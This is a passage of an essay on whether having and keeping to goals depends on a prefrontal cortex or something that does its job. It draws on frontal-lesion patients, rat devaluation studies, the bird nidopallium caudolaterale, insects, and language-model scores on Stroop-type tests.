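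Depression can have a similar effect. Werner-Seidler and colleagues built positive and negative versions of the Six Elements Test, using material that people had to relate to themselves. On the negative version, fifteen depressed people missed about one of the six tasks on average, while fifteen people who had never been depressed missed none. All of them could repeat the instructions accurately at the end. At least half of the depressed group missed nothing, so a minority accounted for all the missed tasks. On the positive version, depressed and non-depressed people did equally well.

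So goal neglect is evidence that a goal has stopped controlling behaviour, but much weaker evidence about why. A lesion, a task with too many new rules, or a mood can cause the same lapse. The same caution applies when a language model ignores an instruction it can repeat correctly.

### A high score and a ruined life

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man they called EVR. He had been a successful accountant with a wife and children until his mid-thirties, when surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, along with much of the lower and inner frontal cortex on both sides. His IQ remained well above average, and he passed the standard tests of frontal function.

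He still lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture his family had warned him against, and divorced twice. He could also struggle with small decisions, spending hours comparing restaurants' menus and seating without choosing one. Damasio later argued that such patients can reason well about their options, but that the options have lost the emotional weight that would normally make one stand out.

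Duncan's early report gives another reason to be careful with the high scores. The most widely used IQ tests average many subtests, each of which depends only slightly on general intelligence. A few tests, such as the Culture Fair, instead rely heavily on solving unfamiliar problems. Duncan tested three patients with major frontal lesions and obvious behavioural problems, whose IQs on a standard test were between 126 and 130. On the Culture Fair they scored about 30 points lower on average. Seven other patients, not chosen for their high IQs, scored 11 points lower than people matched to them for age, background and reading ability.

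The task impurity problem, which Miyake and colleagues raised about low scores, therefore applies to high scores too. A patient can score well overall despite a serious loss if most of the test draws on abilities that the injury spared. This may explain some of the difference between EVR's good scores and his trouble in daily life, but probably not all of it. In a later review, Duncan concludes that a reduced ability to solve new problems explains some executive deficits after frontal damage but not others.

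### Having a goal, keeping to it and carrying it out

A person has a goal, at least in a modest sense, if she understands it and accepts it as her own. She keeps to it if it becomes active again when it is needed. She carries it out if she performs the right actions in the right order. These three usually occur together in ordinary life, so they are easy to treat as one ability.

Shallice and Burgess's patients had the goal and could do every part of the task, but they didn't keep to the goal while busy with something else. The man with the scissors had a different problem. He was agreeing with the instruction as he cut, so he hadn't lost track of it. On Miller and Cohen's account, his goal may have been active but too weak to override his response to the scissors and string.

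The patients who drift towards familiar destinations, whom Moskovitz and colleagues compared with their damaged agent, seem to have kept goals that could guide them once something brought those goals back to mind. They did better when researchers reminded them frequently of the destination or had them repeat it to themselves, while a warning that didn't mention the destination made no difference. This is the best reply to the objection that these people only knew the instructions and never had the goal, as someone can repeat an aim she has no interest in. If the patients hadn't cared about getting there, it is hard to see why hearing the destination again would have helped.

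In akinetic mutism, goals themselves seem to disappear. People with this condition are awake but hardly move or speak on their own initiative. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) says that it can occur when damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, extends into the neighbouring supplementary motor area. This supports the first step of the argument better than anything in the Six Elements Test. But the supplementary motor area helps to start movements and lies outside the prefrontal cortex. Patient R, described in the same paper, has lost about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex but has an intact supplementary motor area, and he tells jokes and chats with the researchers. So the human evidence links the prefrontal cortex much more closely to keeping to goals than to having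 them.

### Phineas Gage and the loss of character

Phineas Gage is the usual example of a man who lost his identity after damage to his frontal lobe. In 1848 he was in charge of a railway gang in Vermont when an explosion drove an iron rod up through his cheek and out of the top of his head. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage had been an efficient and capable foreman, but that afterwards he made many plans, "no sooner arranged than they are abandoned in turn for others". According to Harlow, Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage".

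If Harlow was right, Gage could still form his own goals, since he kept making plans, but he couldn't stick to them. His character had also changed, as often happens after damage to the lower medial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Nobody doubted that he was the same individual for the purposes of medical records or family obligations.

The change may not have lasted, either. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan traced the evidence about Gage and found that later writers had exaggerated the change a good deal. Gage worked in a stable and then spent about seven years in Chile, where he drove a stagecoach. He had to handle a team of horses, deal with passengers and keep to a timetable, which would be hard for someone who couldn't stick to a plan. Macmillan concluded that Gage had made a considerable social recovery, and suggested that the routine of the work helped.

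The evidence on both sides is thin. Harlow published his full description only in 1868, eight years after Gage's death. Nobody gave Gage anything like a modern test, and researchers still disagree about how much of his brain the rod destroyed. But Macmillan's findings make Gage a poor example of permanent loss. They also raise the possibility that a fixed routine helped him in the same way that reminders helped the patients who kept losing their way.

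### Patient R and the sense of self

R's case is a better test of whether a conception of oneself depends on the medial prefrontal cortex, which Mumford counts among the main brain areas for thinking about oneself. In 1980, encephalitis destroyed his right medial prefrontal cortex and part of the left, and the rest of the left looked abnormal in scans. He also lost the structures that form new memories and about 90% of the insula, which some researchers consider essential for self-awareness. His intelligence is in the normal range.

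Philippi and colleagues gave R many tests when he was 57. A researcher secretly put black eye shadow on his nose, and when R saw a mirror fifteen minutes later, he wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. He looked at 32 photographs on two consecutive days and correctly identified every time whether he was in them. In another test, he moved a box across a screen while a computer partly controlled it, and he judged how much control he'd had as accurately as healthy people did. Like most people, he found it more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself.

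He could also think about himself in more abstract ways. He described himself as a "normal person with a bad memory". When an interviewer asked what he would say if he learned that his mind belonged to somebody else, he laughed and asked when the transplant had been. His ratings of his own personality a year apart had a correlation of 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.71 for 53 healthy people.

There were gaps in his self-awareness, though. When the photographs showed only his face, he recognised himself in half of them. He has no sense of smell but insists that he does. He couldn't identify a lemon while blindfolded, claimed to smell it once he could see it, and explained that "sight makes things easier". He also describes himself as introverted, which his family says he was before the illness, but his mother and sister now describe him as outgoing. Philippi and colleagues think his amnesia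 keeps him from updating his picture of himself.

R's case separates two senses of identity, self-conception and character. His conception of himself has stayed remarkably stable, but his character has changed, so it no longer describes him very well.

R's case seriously weakens the idea that self-awareness depends on the medial prefrontal cortex. It doesn't show that self-awareness can survive without any prefrontal cortex, because the outer part of his left prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with working memory and flexible thinking, is intact. The review *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* links damage to that outer region with poor awareness of one's own cognitive problems after head injury, stroke and degenerative disease. Knowing who you are and noticing your own cognitive problems may depend on partly different brain areas.

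### When other people say that someone has changed

Gage's friends thought that he was no longer himself. In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied judgments like theirs by asking 248 people about relatives with one of three diseases: Alzheimer's disease, which typically begins with memory loss; amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of movement; or frontotemporal dementia, which damages the frontal and temporal lobes. A talk collected in the *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (2007) describes how the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia can leave memory and language largely intact at first, while the person begins to shoplift, gamble or make unwanted sexual advances without remorse.

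Relatives saw the greatest change of identity in people with frontotemporal dementia and the least in people with ALS. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, best predicted how much identity change relatives saw. Memory loss had no measurable effect after accounting for the other changes.

This does not prove that identity resides in the prefrontal cortex, because frontotemporal dementia also damages other areas. The relatives were also responding to how someone treated people, which is only loosely related to executive control, since a person could become cruel and still be good at holding a goal in mind or switching tasks.

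In Kevin Tobia's 2015 experiments on what he called the "Phineas Gage effect", some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after an accident like Gage's, and others read about a cruel man who became kind. The change was equally large in both stories, but participants were more inclined to say that the man was no longer the same person when he had become cruel. Whether someone keeps their identity after an injury can't depend on whether other people like the result, so these judgments at least partly measure the observer's approval.

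Both studies measure other people's judgments of identity. We can learn a good deal from them about when a family feels that it has lost someone, but not whether the patient is still the same individual or what he thinks of himself. R's family, for example, would describe him differently from how he describes himself.

### Infants have goals early

Babies are simpler evidence against the view that goals require a mature prefrontal cortex. By about five months, most reach for objects they want. Later in their first year, they pull a cloth towards them to get a toy lying on it, which means doing one thing for the sake of another. The prefrontal cortex keeps developing into early adulthood, so the slow growth of frontal connections that Mumford cites can't explain where goals first come from.

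An immature prefrontal cortex may explain why infants are bad at keeping to goals. In a test that Jean Piaget devised, a baby finds a toy several times in one hiding place and then watches someone hide it in another. At eight or nine months, many babies reach for the old place if they have to wait a few seconds. They want the toy, but they follow a habit formed over only a few reaches. Adele Diamond and Patricia Goldman-Rakic found that adult monkeys made the same mistake after damage to the outer prefrontal cortex.

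Infants' prefrontal cortex is immature, but it is already active in the first year and may contribute to even the earliest reaching. Infants therefore show that a creature can have goals with very little executive control, but they can't show that it could have goals without any.

### Why lesions can mislead

A head injury, tumour or infection rarely destroys the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides, and it often harms other areas and the connections between them. An ability may therefore survive because some prefrontal tissue remains. Prefrontal damage also may not be the only cause of a lost ability, and R's memory loss is a clear example.

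At the Brazilian symposium, the neurologist Benito Damasceno discussed patients with extensive prefrontal damage on both sides who could still work out what other people were thinking. He suggested three explanations, which apply just as well to goals. Other regions in a widespread network might be enough to support the ability, the ability might have recovered after the injury, or the tests might not measure what they are supposed to. Duncan's review gives some support to the first explanation in the case of executive control, because the system he describes for assembling complex behaviour includes parts of the parietal cortex, further back in the brain.

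Most of these patients also grew up with a working prefrontal cortex. EVR had trained as an accountant before his operation, and R's picture of himself dates from before his illness. Some of what they kept may have come from years of using control they later lost. Their losses might be misleading too, because the rest of an adult brain has developed to work alongside a prefrontal cortex and may cope badly without it.

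Injury in childhood comes closer than adult injury to never having had a prefrontal cortex, but the results are hard to interpret. *From Falls to Frontal Lobe Dysfunction* reports on a patient who had an average IQ and only mild executive weaknesses when doctors assessed him as a child after a brain injury. Later he had serious trouble with planning, changing rules and holding back impulses. This is one case, and his difficulties may have grown for other reasons. Even so, a child's brain doesn't necessarily make up for the damage, and the full effects may not appear for years.

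Whatever training has built inside a language model developed without a prefrontal cortex, so we can't judge from patients' failures how well the model works without one. Animals that evolved without a prefrontal cortex are a closer comparison.

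## Goals in animals that have no prefrontal cortex

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal's action has a goal. A rat first learns that pressing a lever brings food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that leads it to associate the food with illness. If the rat then presses the lever less, the food's value was guiding its behaviour. If it keeps pressing at the same rate, it is acting out of habit.

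The lever delivers no food during this final test, so the rat can't learn from pressing it that the food has lost its appeal. It has to combine its memory of what the lever brings with its present appetite. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the usual version, in which rats earn food pellets from one lever and sugar solution from another, and then have their fill of one. A general loss of appetite should reduce pressing on both levers, so a larger drop on the lever that earned the food they just filled up on shows that they remember which food each lever brings.

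This is a modest kind of goal, because a rat can pass the test without being able to keep an aim through an interruption or reflect on what it wants. But the test does show whether the rat wants an outcome or is merely repeating a movement, which nobody can tell by watching it press a lever.

### What prefrontal damage does to rats

In 1998, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson reported that rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex no longer adjusted their lever pressing when a food lost its value. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau followed this up in 2003 by studying the prelimbic cortex separately from the infralimbic cortex just below it. Each rat practised much more on one lever, which earned it about 500 rewards, than on another, which earned it 50.

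Rats with no brain damage pressed the less practised lever less often after filling up on the food it brought. Filling up made no difference to how often they pressed the well-practised lever, because pressing it had become a habit. Rats with prelimbic damage learned to press as quickly as the others, but filling up made no difference on either lever, because the damage had left them with only habits. Rats with infralimbic damage pressed both levers less often after filling up, because the damage had stopped the habit from taking over.

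The rats with prelimbic damage still cared what they ate. After filling up on a food, they refused more of it and, like the healthy rats, went to the food tray less often. But they did not press the lever for that food any less.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* says this makes a strong case that the prelimbic cortex is crucial for goal-directed action, but adds that researchers disagree about which part of the primate brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic cortex. The result supports the first step of the argument more directly than most of the patient evidence, because it is about whether an action has a goal at all. As a human parallel, *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses six patients with damage to the lower medial prefrontal cortex who had trouble with an adapted version of the test.

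Later work on rats complicates this. According to *Where Actions Meet Outcomes*, prelimbic damage impairs performance on the test only if it comes before training. A rat that has already learned what the lever brings can still adjust its behaviour after losing its prelimbic cortex. *Central Thalamic-Medial Prefrontal Control of Adaptive Responding in the Rat* also concludes that the region seems essential for acquiring goal-directed behaviour but not for expressing it. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) call its role "transient".

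The prelimbic cortex isn't the only region involved. In *Goal-directed responding is sensitive to lesions to the prelimbic cortex* (2009), Coutureau, Marchand and Di Scala found that damage to part of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, also disrupts goal-directed pressing. *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes* (2012), by Coutureau and a different group of colleagues, reports that rats could adjust to some changes in the link between pressing and food without their medial prefrontal cortex. It seems that the prelimbic cortex helps a rat learn what its action is for, and that other parts of the brain can then use what the rat has learned.

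These rats, like the human patients, grew up with a prefrontal cortex. Birds never have one.

### A hub at the back of the bird's brain

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and their forebrains evolved very differently. A mammal's cortex is a layered sheet, while most of a bird's forebrain is made of clusters of cells. However, some of the bird's sensory areas have a column-like organisation that resembles cortex.

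The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), towards the back and side of the bird forebrain, matters most here. Rose and Colombo (2005) point out in *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain* that it is neither cortical nor frontal, but they and many other researchers consider it a functional analogue of the prefrontal cortex.

One reason is that the NCL receives visual, auditory and touch information that other areas have already processed, and sends signals to areas that control movement. It is therefore well placed to influence how a bird responds to what it perceives. Like the prefrontal cortex, it also gets a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward.

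Animals with damage to either region do badly when they have to alternate between two choices after a delay, or when the rewarded choice changes, but they can still tell simple patterns apart. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in either region also impairs performance on this kind of task.

Recordings from single neurons support the same conclusion. *"Prefrontal" Neuronal Foundations of Visual Asymmetries in Pigeons* (Xiao and Güntürkün, 2022) lists studies in which NCL neurons in pigeons and crows behaved like prefrontal neurons in monkeys while the birds held something in memory, judged the value of a stimulus or followed an abstract rule. Xiao and Güntürkün also recorded from six pigeons that had to respond to some colours and not others. Most of the neurons involved in the left NCL peaked in activity just before the bird responded, early enough to have influenced the response, while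 most of those in the right NCL peaked too late to do so.

The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) in birds doesn't match the primate prefrontal cortex exactly. In primates, one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, is a major source of input to the prefrontal cortex. The NCL gets its main thalamic input from a part that most anatomists don't regard as the equivalent. The NCL can still have a similar function despite this difference in ancestry and wiring.

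Most of the evidence for this anatomy came from pigeons, which people don't usually think of as clever. Kersten, Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale*, injected dyes that travel along nerve fibres into the NCL of three carrion crows. The connections were broadly like a pigeon's, with inputs from several senses and a strong output to a region that controls movement. They also found an input from the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory, that earlier studies had not reported in pigeons.

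Carrion crows have about nine times as many neurons as pigeons in the nidopallium, the larger region that contains the NCL. They also learn abstract rules much faster, according to *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022). If the wiring is similar, the number of neurons may explain a good part of the difference, though tracing connections can't show this.

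### Telling a pigeon to forget

Rose and Colombo's experiment shows most clearly what the NCL does. They trained five homing pigeons on a memory task. A bird saw a sample, such as a circle or a dot, and pecked it three times. A two-second signal then indicated whether the bird should remember the sample or forget it. For some birds the signals were a high and a low tone, and for others two visual patterns.

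A delay of three seconds followed. On "remember" trials, the circle and the dot then appeared side by side, and the bird earned wheat by pecking the one it had seen before. On "forget" trials, nothing appeared and the trial ended, so the birds gained nothing by remembering the sample after a forget signal. They needed an average of 214 sessions and more than 14,000 trials to master this stage.

To test whether the birds had forgotten, Rose and Colombo occasionally gave a test after the forget signal, which normally meant that no test would follow. The four birds that took these surprise tests chose correctly 43.8% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 78.5% after the remember signal. Surprise tests had to be rare, or the birds would have learned not to trust the forget signal. There were only four in each of eight sessions, or 32 in all.

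Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 124 neurons in the NCL. Of these, 83 (67%) were more or less active during the delay than between trials. Some changed their activity after only one of the two samples and others after both, giving 136 instances of delay activity. In 120 of these (88%), the activity lasted through the delay after the remember signal but returned to its resting level after the forget signal. Counting each neuron only once lowers the share to 76%.

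This looks a lot like what Miller and Cohen say a controller has to do, which is to keep a pattern of activity going while the task needs it and drop it afterwards. But the remember signal also meant that the bird might soon get wheat and should watch the keys where the test would appear. Rose and Colombo accept that the neurons could have been responding to either of these.

This is more of a worry because, by their own count, 53 of the 83 neurons showed delay activity after both samples. A neuron whose activity is the same after a circle as after a dot can't by itself store which one the bird saw. It might be tracking the prospect of food. The recordings also can't establish whether the NCL controls the bird's memory or reflects control from somewhere else. Rose and Colombo think the NCL does the controlling, but they base this mainly on its connections and the effects of damage to it.

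A newer experiment suggests that a second brain region contributes to executive control alongside the NCL. In *Executive Control of Sequence Behavior in Pigeons Involves Two Distinct Brain Regions* (2023), Hahn and Rose taught two pigeons two sequences of four pecks. After a run of correct trials, the correct sequence switched without warning. A bird could discover the switch only by getting the first peck wrong, and it then had to stop one sequence and start the other. On the second, third and fourth pecks, both birds were right almost 99% of the time.

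Hahn and Rose recorded from the NCL and from a region further forward called the NIML. Neuron activity in both regions reflected which sequence the bird was performing and which step it had reached. The NCL was more involved in evaluating the outcome, and the NIML in the steps themselves. The study used only two birds, so exactly how the regions divide these roles is uncertain, but control in the pigeon seems to depend on a network, as it does in humans.

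### Ravens that seem to plan

Remembering a circle for five seconds, as a pigeon can, is much simpler than planning for Friday, as a person can. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested five ravens over longer periods. The ravens first learned to open a box with a stone tool. Later they saw the box with no tool available, and then the experimenters took the box away. An hour after that, the experimenters let the ravens pick one object from a tray that held the tool and several useless items. They brought the box back fifteen minutes later.

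The ravens usually picked the tool and then used it. They did much the same with a token they could exchange for food, and they still did well when they had to wait overnight. They often passed up a small treat to take the tool, which would get them a better treat later. Ravens don't regularly use tools in the wild and they don't barter, so they probably didn't inherit specific habits for these tasks.

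Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied that the ravens didn't need to think about the future. The tool and the token had already brought them food many times, so the birds might just have come to like those objects. Johan Lind supported this explanation in 2018 with a computer model that learned only by association. In the model, an object that regularly leads to food acquires a value of its own, which can exceed that of a small treat. The model made choices much like the ravens'. Kabadayi and Osvath have continued to argue that the ravens planned.

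Lind's model shows that association could be enough to explain the ravens' choices, but not that the ravens relied on it. A devaluation test could help to decide whether they did. Suppose one tool opened a box of meat and another a box of cheese, and a raven ate its fill of meat before choosing a tool. If association had merely made it like both tools, it would have no reason to prefer the one for cheese. A preference for that tool would suggest that the raven was choosing with the outcome in mind.

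Nicola Clayton and Dickinson ran a similar experiment with scrub jays in 1999. The jays hid peanuts and dog kibble in different places, then ate as much as they wanted of one of the two foods. Afterwards they searched mainly where they had hidden the other food, even though the experimenters had emptied the hiding places. So the jays combined their memory of where they had hidden each food with what they wanted at the time.

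This is good evidence, but the rat results are a reason for caution. Rats with prelimbic damage also visited the food tray less when the food had lost its appeal, even though their lever pressing didn't change. Going to a place associated with food may depend on a simpler kind of learning than acting to get food, and the jays' searching could be more like the tray visits.

Some evidence also suggests that birds can set aside a misleading memory. In *Goffin's Cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) Can Solve a Novel Problem*, Bobrowicz, O'Hara and colleagues (2021) taught cockatoos to open one box with a tool, and then a second box that worked differently. The next day, the birds got a third box that looked like the second but worked like the first. Four birds reached this test and two solved it, one after failing with another set of boxes. Birds without relevant training failed in all seven attempts.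 The numbers are tiny, but the successful birds did something close to what people do in the Stroop task, where the first response that comes to mind is wrong.

### Octopuses and insects

Birds and mammals share the basic plan of a vertebrate brain, but octopuses and insects don't. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, and more than half of them are in its arms. An arm disconnected from the brain can still extend fairly normally when stimulated, so the arms can control much of the detail of a movement without the brain.

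Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed in 2011 that octopuses could learn to guide an arm through a maze to food they could see. The route took the arm out of the water, so the arm couldn't find the food by tasting the water. This suggests that an octopus can aim at something, but the experiment wasn't a devaluation test, because the food never lost its value to the octopus.

A test with a lever should be possible in octopuses, because in 1959 Peter Dews trained three of them to pull one for pieces of fish. Two pulled it fairly steadily, and the third pulled so hard that it broke the lever.

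Research on insects has come closer to the rat experiment. Makoto Mizunami and colleagues (2019) taught crickets to connect a smell with water, then let them drink as much as they wanted. After a little training, the crickets stopped responding to the smell once they had drunk their fill. After a lot of training, they kept responding. This is much like the healthy rats' change from goal to habit. But the water had come with the smell whatever the crickets did, so they hadn't learned that an action would produce it. The crickets that stopped responding may also have done so just because they weren't thirsty, a possibility that the rat experiment rules out by using two different foods.

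In a 2017 experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched another bee earn sugar water by moving the furthest of three balls to a target. When their turn came, they usually moved the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour. If they had only been copying movements, they should have moved the furthest one. They seem to have learned what result to aim for and found an easier way to achieve it.

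The most direct evidence for a goal inside an insect comes from fruit flies, which can keep walking in one direction for a long time. In 2024, Peter Mussells Pires, Gaby Maimon and colleagues identified neurons whose activity indicates the direction a fly is trying to go, even when it is temporarily facing another way. Other neurons compare that direction with the one the fly is facing and turn it back on course. When the researchers stimulated the first set, the flies headed in a direction the researchers had chosen.

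That is a maintained goal in a very simple form. The fly has no prefrontal cortex, but it holds this goal in the central complex, a specialised structure in the middle of its brain that helps keep it on course.

### Whether any animal manages without a controller

The second step of the argument is false if "such a structure" means a prefrontal cortex. Birds don't have one, yet pigeons control what they keep in memory and switch between sequences of actions, and jays search for the food they currently want. Counting the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) as "such a structure" would mean giving up the requirement for the same anatomy.

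Birds have a brain hub that does a similar job to the prefrontal cortex, so they don't refute the claim that goals require this function and, if anything, support it. Birds and mammals evolved their hubs separately, yet the hubs have similar connections and damage to them has similar effects, as we would expect if flexible control were hard to achieve any other way. This evidence is only suggestive, because both groups inherited a centralised brain to build on.

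Probably no animal could show that having goals requires no executive control, because something has to keep the animal on its goal. An animal could more easily show that this control doesn't require a dedicated module, by pursuing goals with control spread through its whole body. Octopuses are the most promising candidates because their arms do so much on their own, but they also have a large central brain with specialised parts.

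Jellyfish and starfish have no central brain. Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported in 2023 that box jellyfish can learn from collisions to avoid obstacles, using small clusters of neurons beside their eyes. Starfish coordinate hundreds of tiny feet to crawl towards food. Neither case shows that the animal, like the rats, acts with an outcome in mind. So far, good evidence of goals in this sense comes only from animals with some kind of control centre.

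The idea of a single module still looks too simple. Rats can keep acting for an outcome after losing the region that helped them learn about it, and pigeons use at least two regions to manage a sequence. A machine's lack of a cortex is therefore no evidence that it lacks goals. It would be much better evidence if the machine had nothing that did the job of the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) in birds. Researchers worked out what the NCL does by tracing its connections, recording from it and damaging it. They could not have guessed its role from its appearance, because it looks little like a prefrontal cortex.

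## How language models do on tests of executive control

Most researchers who ask whether a language model has executive control have started by giving it the tests that psychologists give people, which is easier than the work on the bird's NCL.

Scores go out of date quickly because a weakness in one model may be gone from the next, so every score should be reported with the model's name and a date. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* used a set of Italian clinical tests of prefrontal functioning on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which came out in 2022 and 2023. One of the tests asks for estimates of things that hardly anyone knows exactly. GPT-3.5 made large errors on it by human standards, but GPT-4, released months later, scored in the normal range. Llama 2 gave answers so bizarre that a patient who gave them would have counted as impaired.

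### Naming colours on long lists

The most discussed result comes from a version of the Stroop task. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, pictures of up to 40 words and asked them either to read the words or to name their colours. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS Nexus published it in June 2026.

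*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes five kinds of list. Three used colour words, which all matched their ink, all clashed with it, or were a mix of both. Of the other two, one used neutral office words and the other used strings of the letter X.

On short lists, the models performed much like people, doing slightly worse when the word and ink colour clashed than when they matched. When every word was mismatched, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly on lists of five words, 57% on lists of ten, 22% on lists of 20 and 15% on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell later, to 76% at 20 words and 24% at 40. These figures are from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* and agree with those in the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*. When a list mixed matching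 and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell to nearly zero.

Dolan gives lower figures, which he describes as results for mismatched words, of 1% for GPT-4o at both 20 and 40 words and 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40. They are probably for the mismatched words in mixed lists, which would fit the press release.

The other conditions help to explain the failure. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes word reading as near-perfect and colour naming on matching lists as excellent, even when the lists were long. heise's *Stroop effect* reports some decline at 40 words on the matching lists, but no errors on the strings of X. So the models could see the colours and keep their place in a list, but when there was a word to read, they read it instead of naming its colour.

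In January 2025 the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got three of the ten wrong. This resembles the patients who could state a rule while breaking it, but the parallel is weak because it rests on a single conversation in which nobody had asked the model to do anything.

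People maintain about 95% accuracy for as long as an hour, according to TechRadar. The comparison is slightly inexact, because most modern versions of the task show people one word at a time, while the models received the whole list at once. But the cards in the original 1935 experiment held a hundred words each, and people completed them slowly and with few mistakes, so the difference between people and these two models is real.

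In September 2025, the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvement. Companies have released several generations of models since then, and the result may not hold for them.

### Whether the fault is structural

Patel and colleagues think the cause is the transformer's design. Patel told Dolan that the models lack "an explicit mechanism for top-down modulation". In a person, he says, the rule "name the colour" gives one response priority from the outset and suppresses the other. A transformer's attention can only weaken the reading habit, and on a long list enough of the habit remains that the model starts reading the words instead of naming their colours.

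GPT-4o got 91% of the mismatched colours right on lists of five words, which is evidence against the stronger claim that executive control is missing. If the instruction had no influence on the reading habit, the model should have read those words instead of naming their colours. In the example with invented numbers used earlier to explain Miller and Cohen's account, this looks like a goal signal that is strong enough on a short list but too weak on a long one. Patel's phrase "a soft constraint" fits the data better than the word "lack" does.

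The experiment also can't show that the transformer design causes the poor results, because it compares transformers with people, who differ from them in many ways besides having a prefrontal cortex. Comparing two networks that differed only in an added control mechanism would be much more informative.

Some models can avoid the problem. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run a short program that names every colour correctly. Patel considers both this and written step-by-step reasoning to be ways of dodging the test. He points out that people can cheat too, by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words, and that nobody would accept a score obtained that way.

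He is right if the question is how well a system can suppress a habit, but less clearly right if it is whether the system can keep to a goal. Someone who has been told to name colours, and squints at the page so that the words won't distract her, is keeping to her goal rather well, because she has noticed a threat to it and found a way around it. A model that completes a task by writing a program is at least doing what the user asked. This should count for something on the functional reading of the argument, which allows the job to be done by any means.

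Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task". He expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists reliably, but he thinks this would be a skill specific to the task and not general control. Miller and Cohen would agree that practice can produce such a skill, since a well-trained response needs no help from a goal. But this limits the Stroop task as a test of Patel's structural claim, because failure supports the claim while success after more training doesn't count against it. A test that could count for or against the claim would need conflicts of a kind that the model hadn't practised.

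### The same interference read the other way

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, found the same kind of interference and took it as a sign that some executive control is present. They tested 108 vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, on the Stroop task and two flanker tasks. In a flanker task, one has to identify the letter or number in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours. Each picture showed a single problem with two possible answers, so there were no long lists.

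The researchers added harder "squared" versions, in which the answer options also contain conflicts. In the Stroop version, the model sees a colour word in coloured ink and has to choose the word that names the ink colour. The answer options are also colour words in coloured ink. On the ordinary tasks, some models were guessing, some did well only when nothing conflicted, and some were nearly perfect. GPT-4o handled the ordinary conflicts but had trouble with the squared ones.

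Luo and colleagues compare the models' performance with that of people who have little time to respond, and conclude that a limited form of human-like executive function may have emerged in these models. Patel and colleagues saw a deficiency in one of the same models. The data don't conflict, because GPT-4o can do almost perfectly when tested on one word but very badly on forty.

Neither conclusion follows from the interference itself. A system would show no interference if it had no reading habit, or if it had perfect control over it. An intermediate amount would be expected if something partly counteracted the habit, which could be a general controller or a skill learned from similar examples. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models use one control mechanism across tasks. That claim would have more support if models that do well on one kind of conflict also did well on others, and if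 their general ability didn't explain the pattern.

### Fifty-four models and thirteen tests

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence on this in *CogBattery*, where they gave 13 tests to each of 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The human scores came from earlier studies.

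The tests were entirely in text, so in the Stroop task a written colour label replaced the ink, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the label and word matched to 55.5% when they didn't. Human accuracy on the original task fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. On mismatched trials, the models answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for humans, so about five in six of the models' errors were the kind the task is designed to provoke.

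The table gives the human and model averages for four tests. Averages over such a mixed group of models hide much of the variation between them, so the table also shows how far the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more were from the human average.

| What Hou and colleagues measured | Humans | All 54 models | Nine largest models, compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and label clash | 5.1% | 37.1% | 4.3 points more |
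| Flanker: extra errors when the neighbours clash | 5.9% | 12.5% | 10.0 points more |
| Go/no-go: responding when one should hold back | 21.4% | 25.4% | 21.4 points fewer |
| 2-back: claiming a match on an ordinary letter | 7.1% | 32.8% | 35.1 points more |

On the Stroop task, the large models come close to humans. The remaining difference is uncertain enough that there may be none, and only three of the nine showed more interference than people did. If small models fail a test and larger ones of broadly the same design mostly pass it, the design probably doesn't fully explain the failures. The average for all 54 models is therefore a poor guide to how well a large one can do. These results don't refute Patel and colleagues, whose models also did well until the lists grew long.

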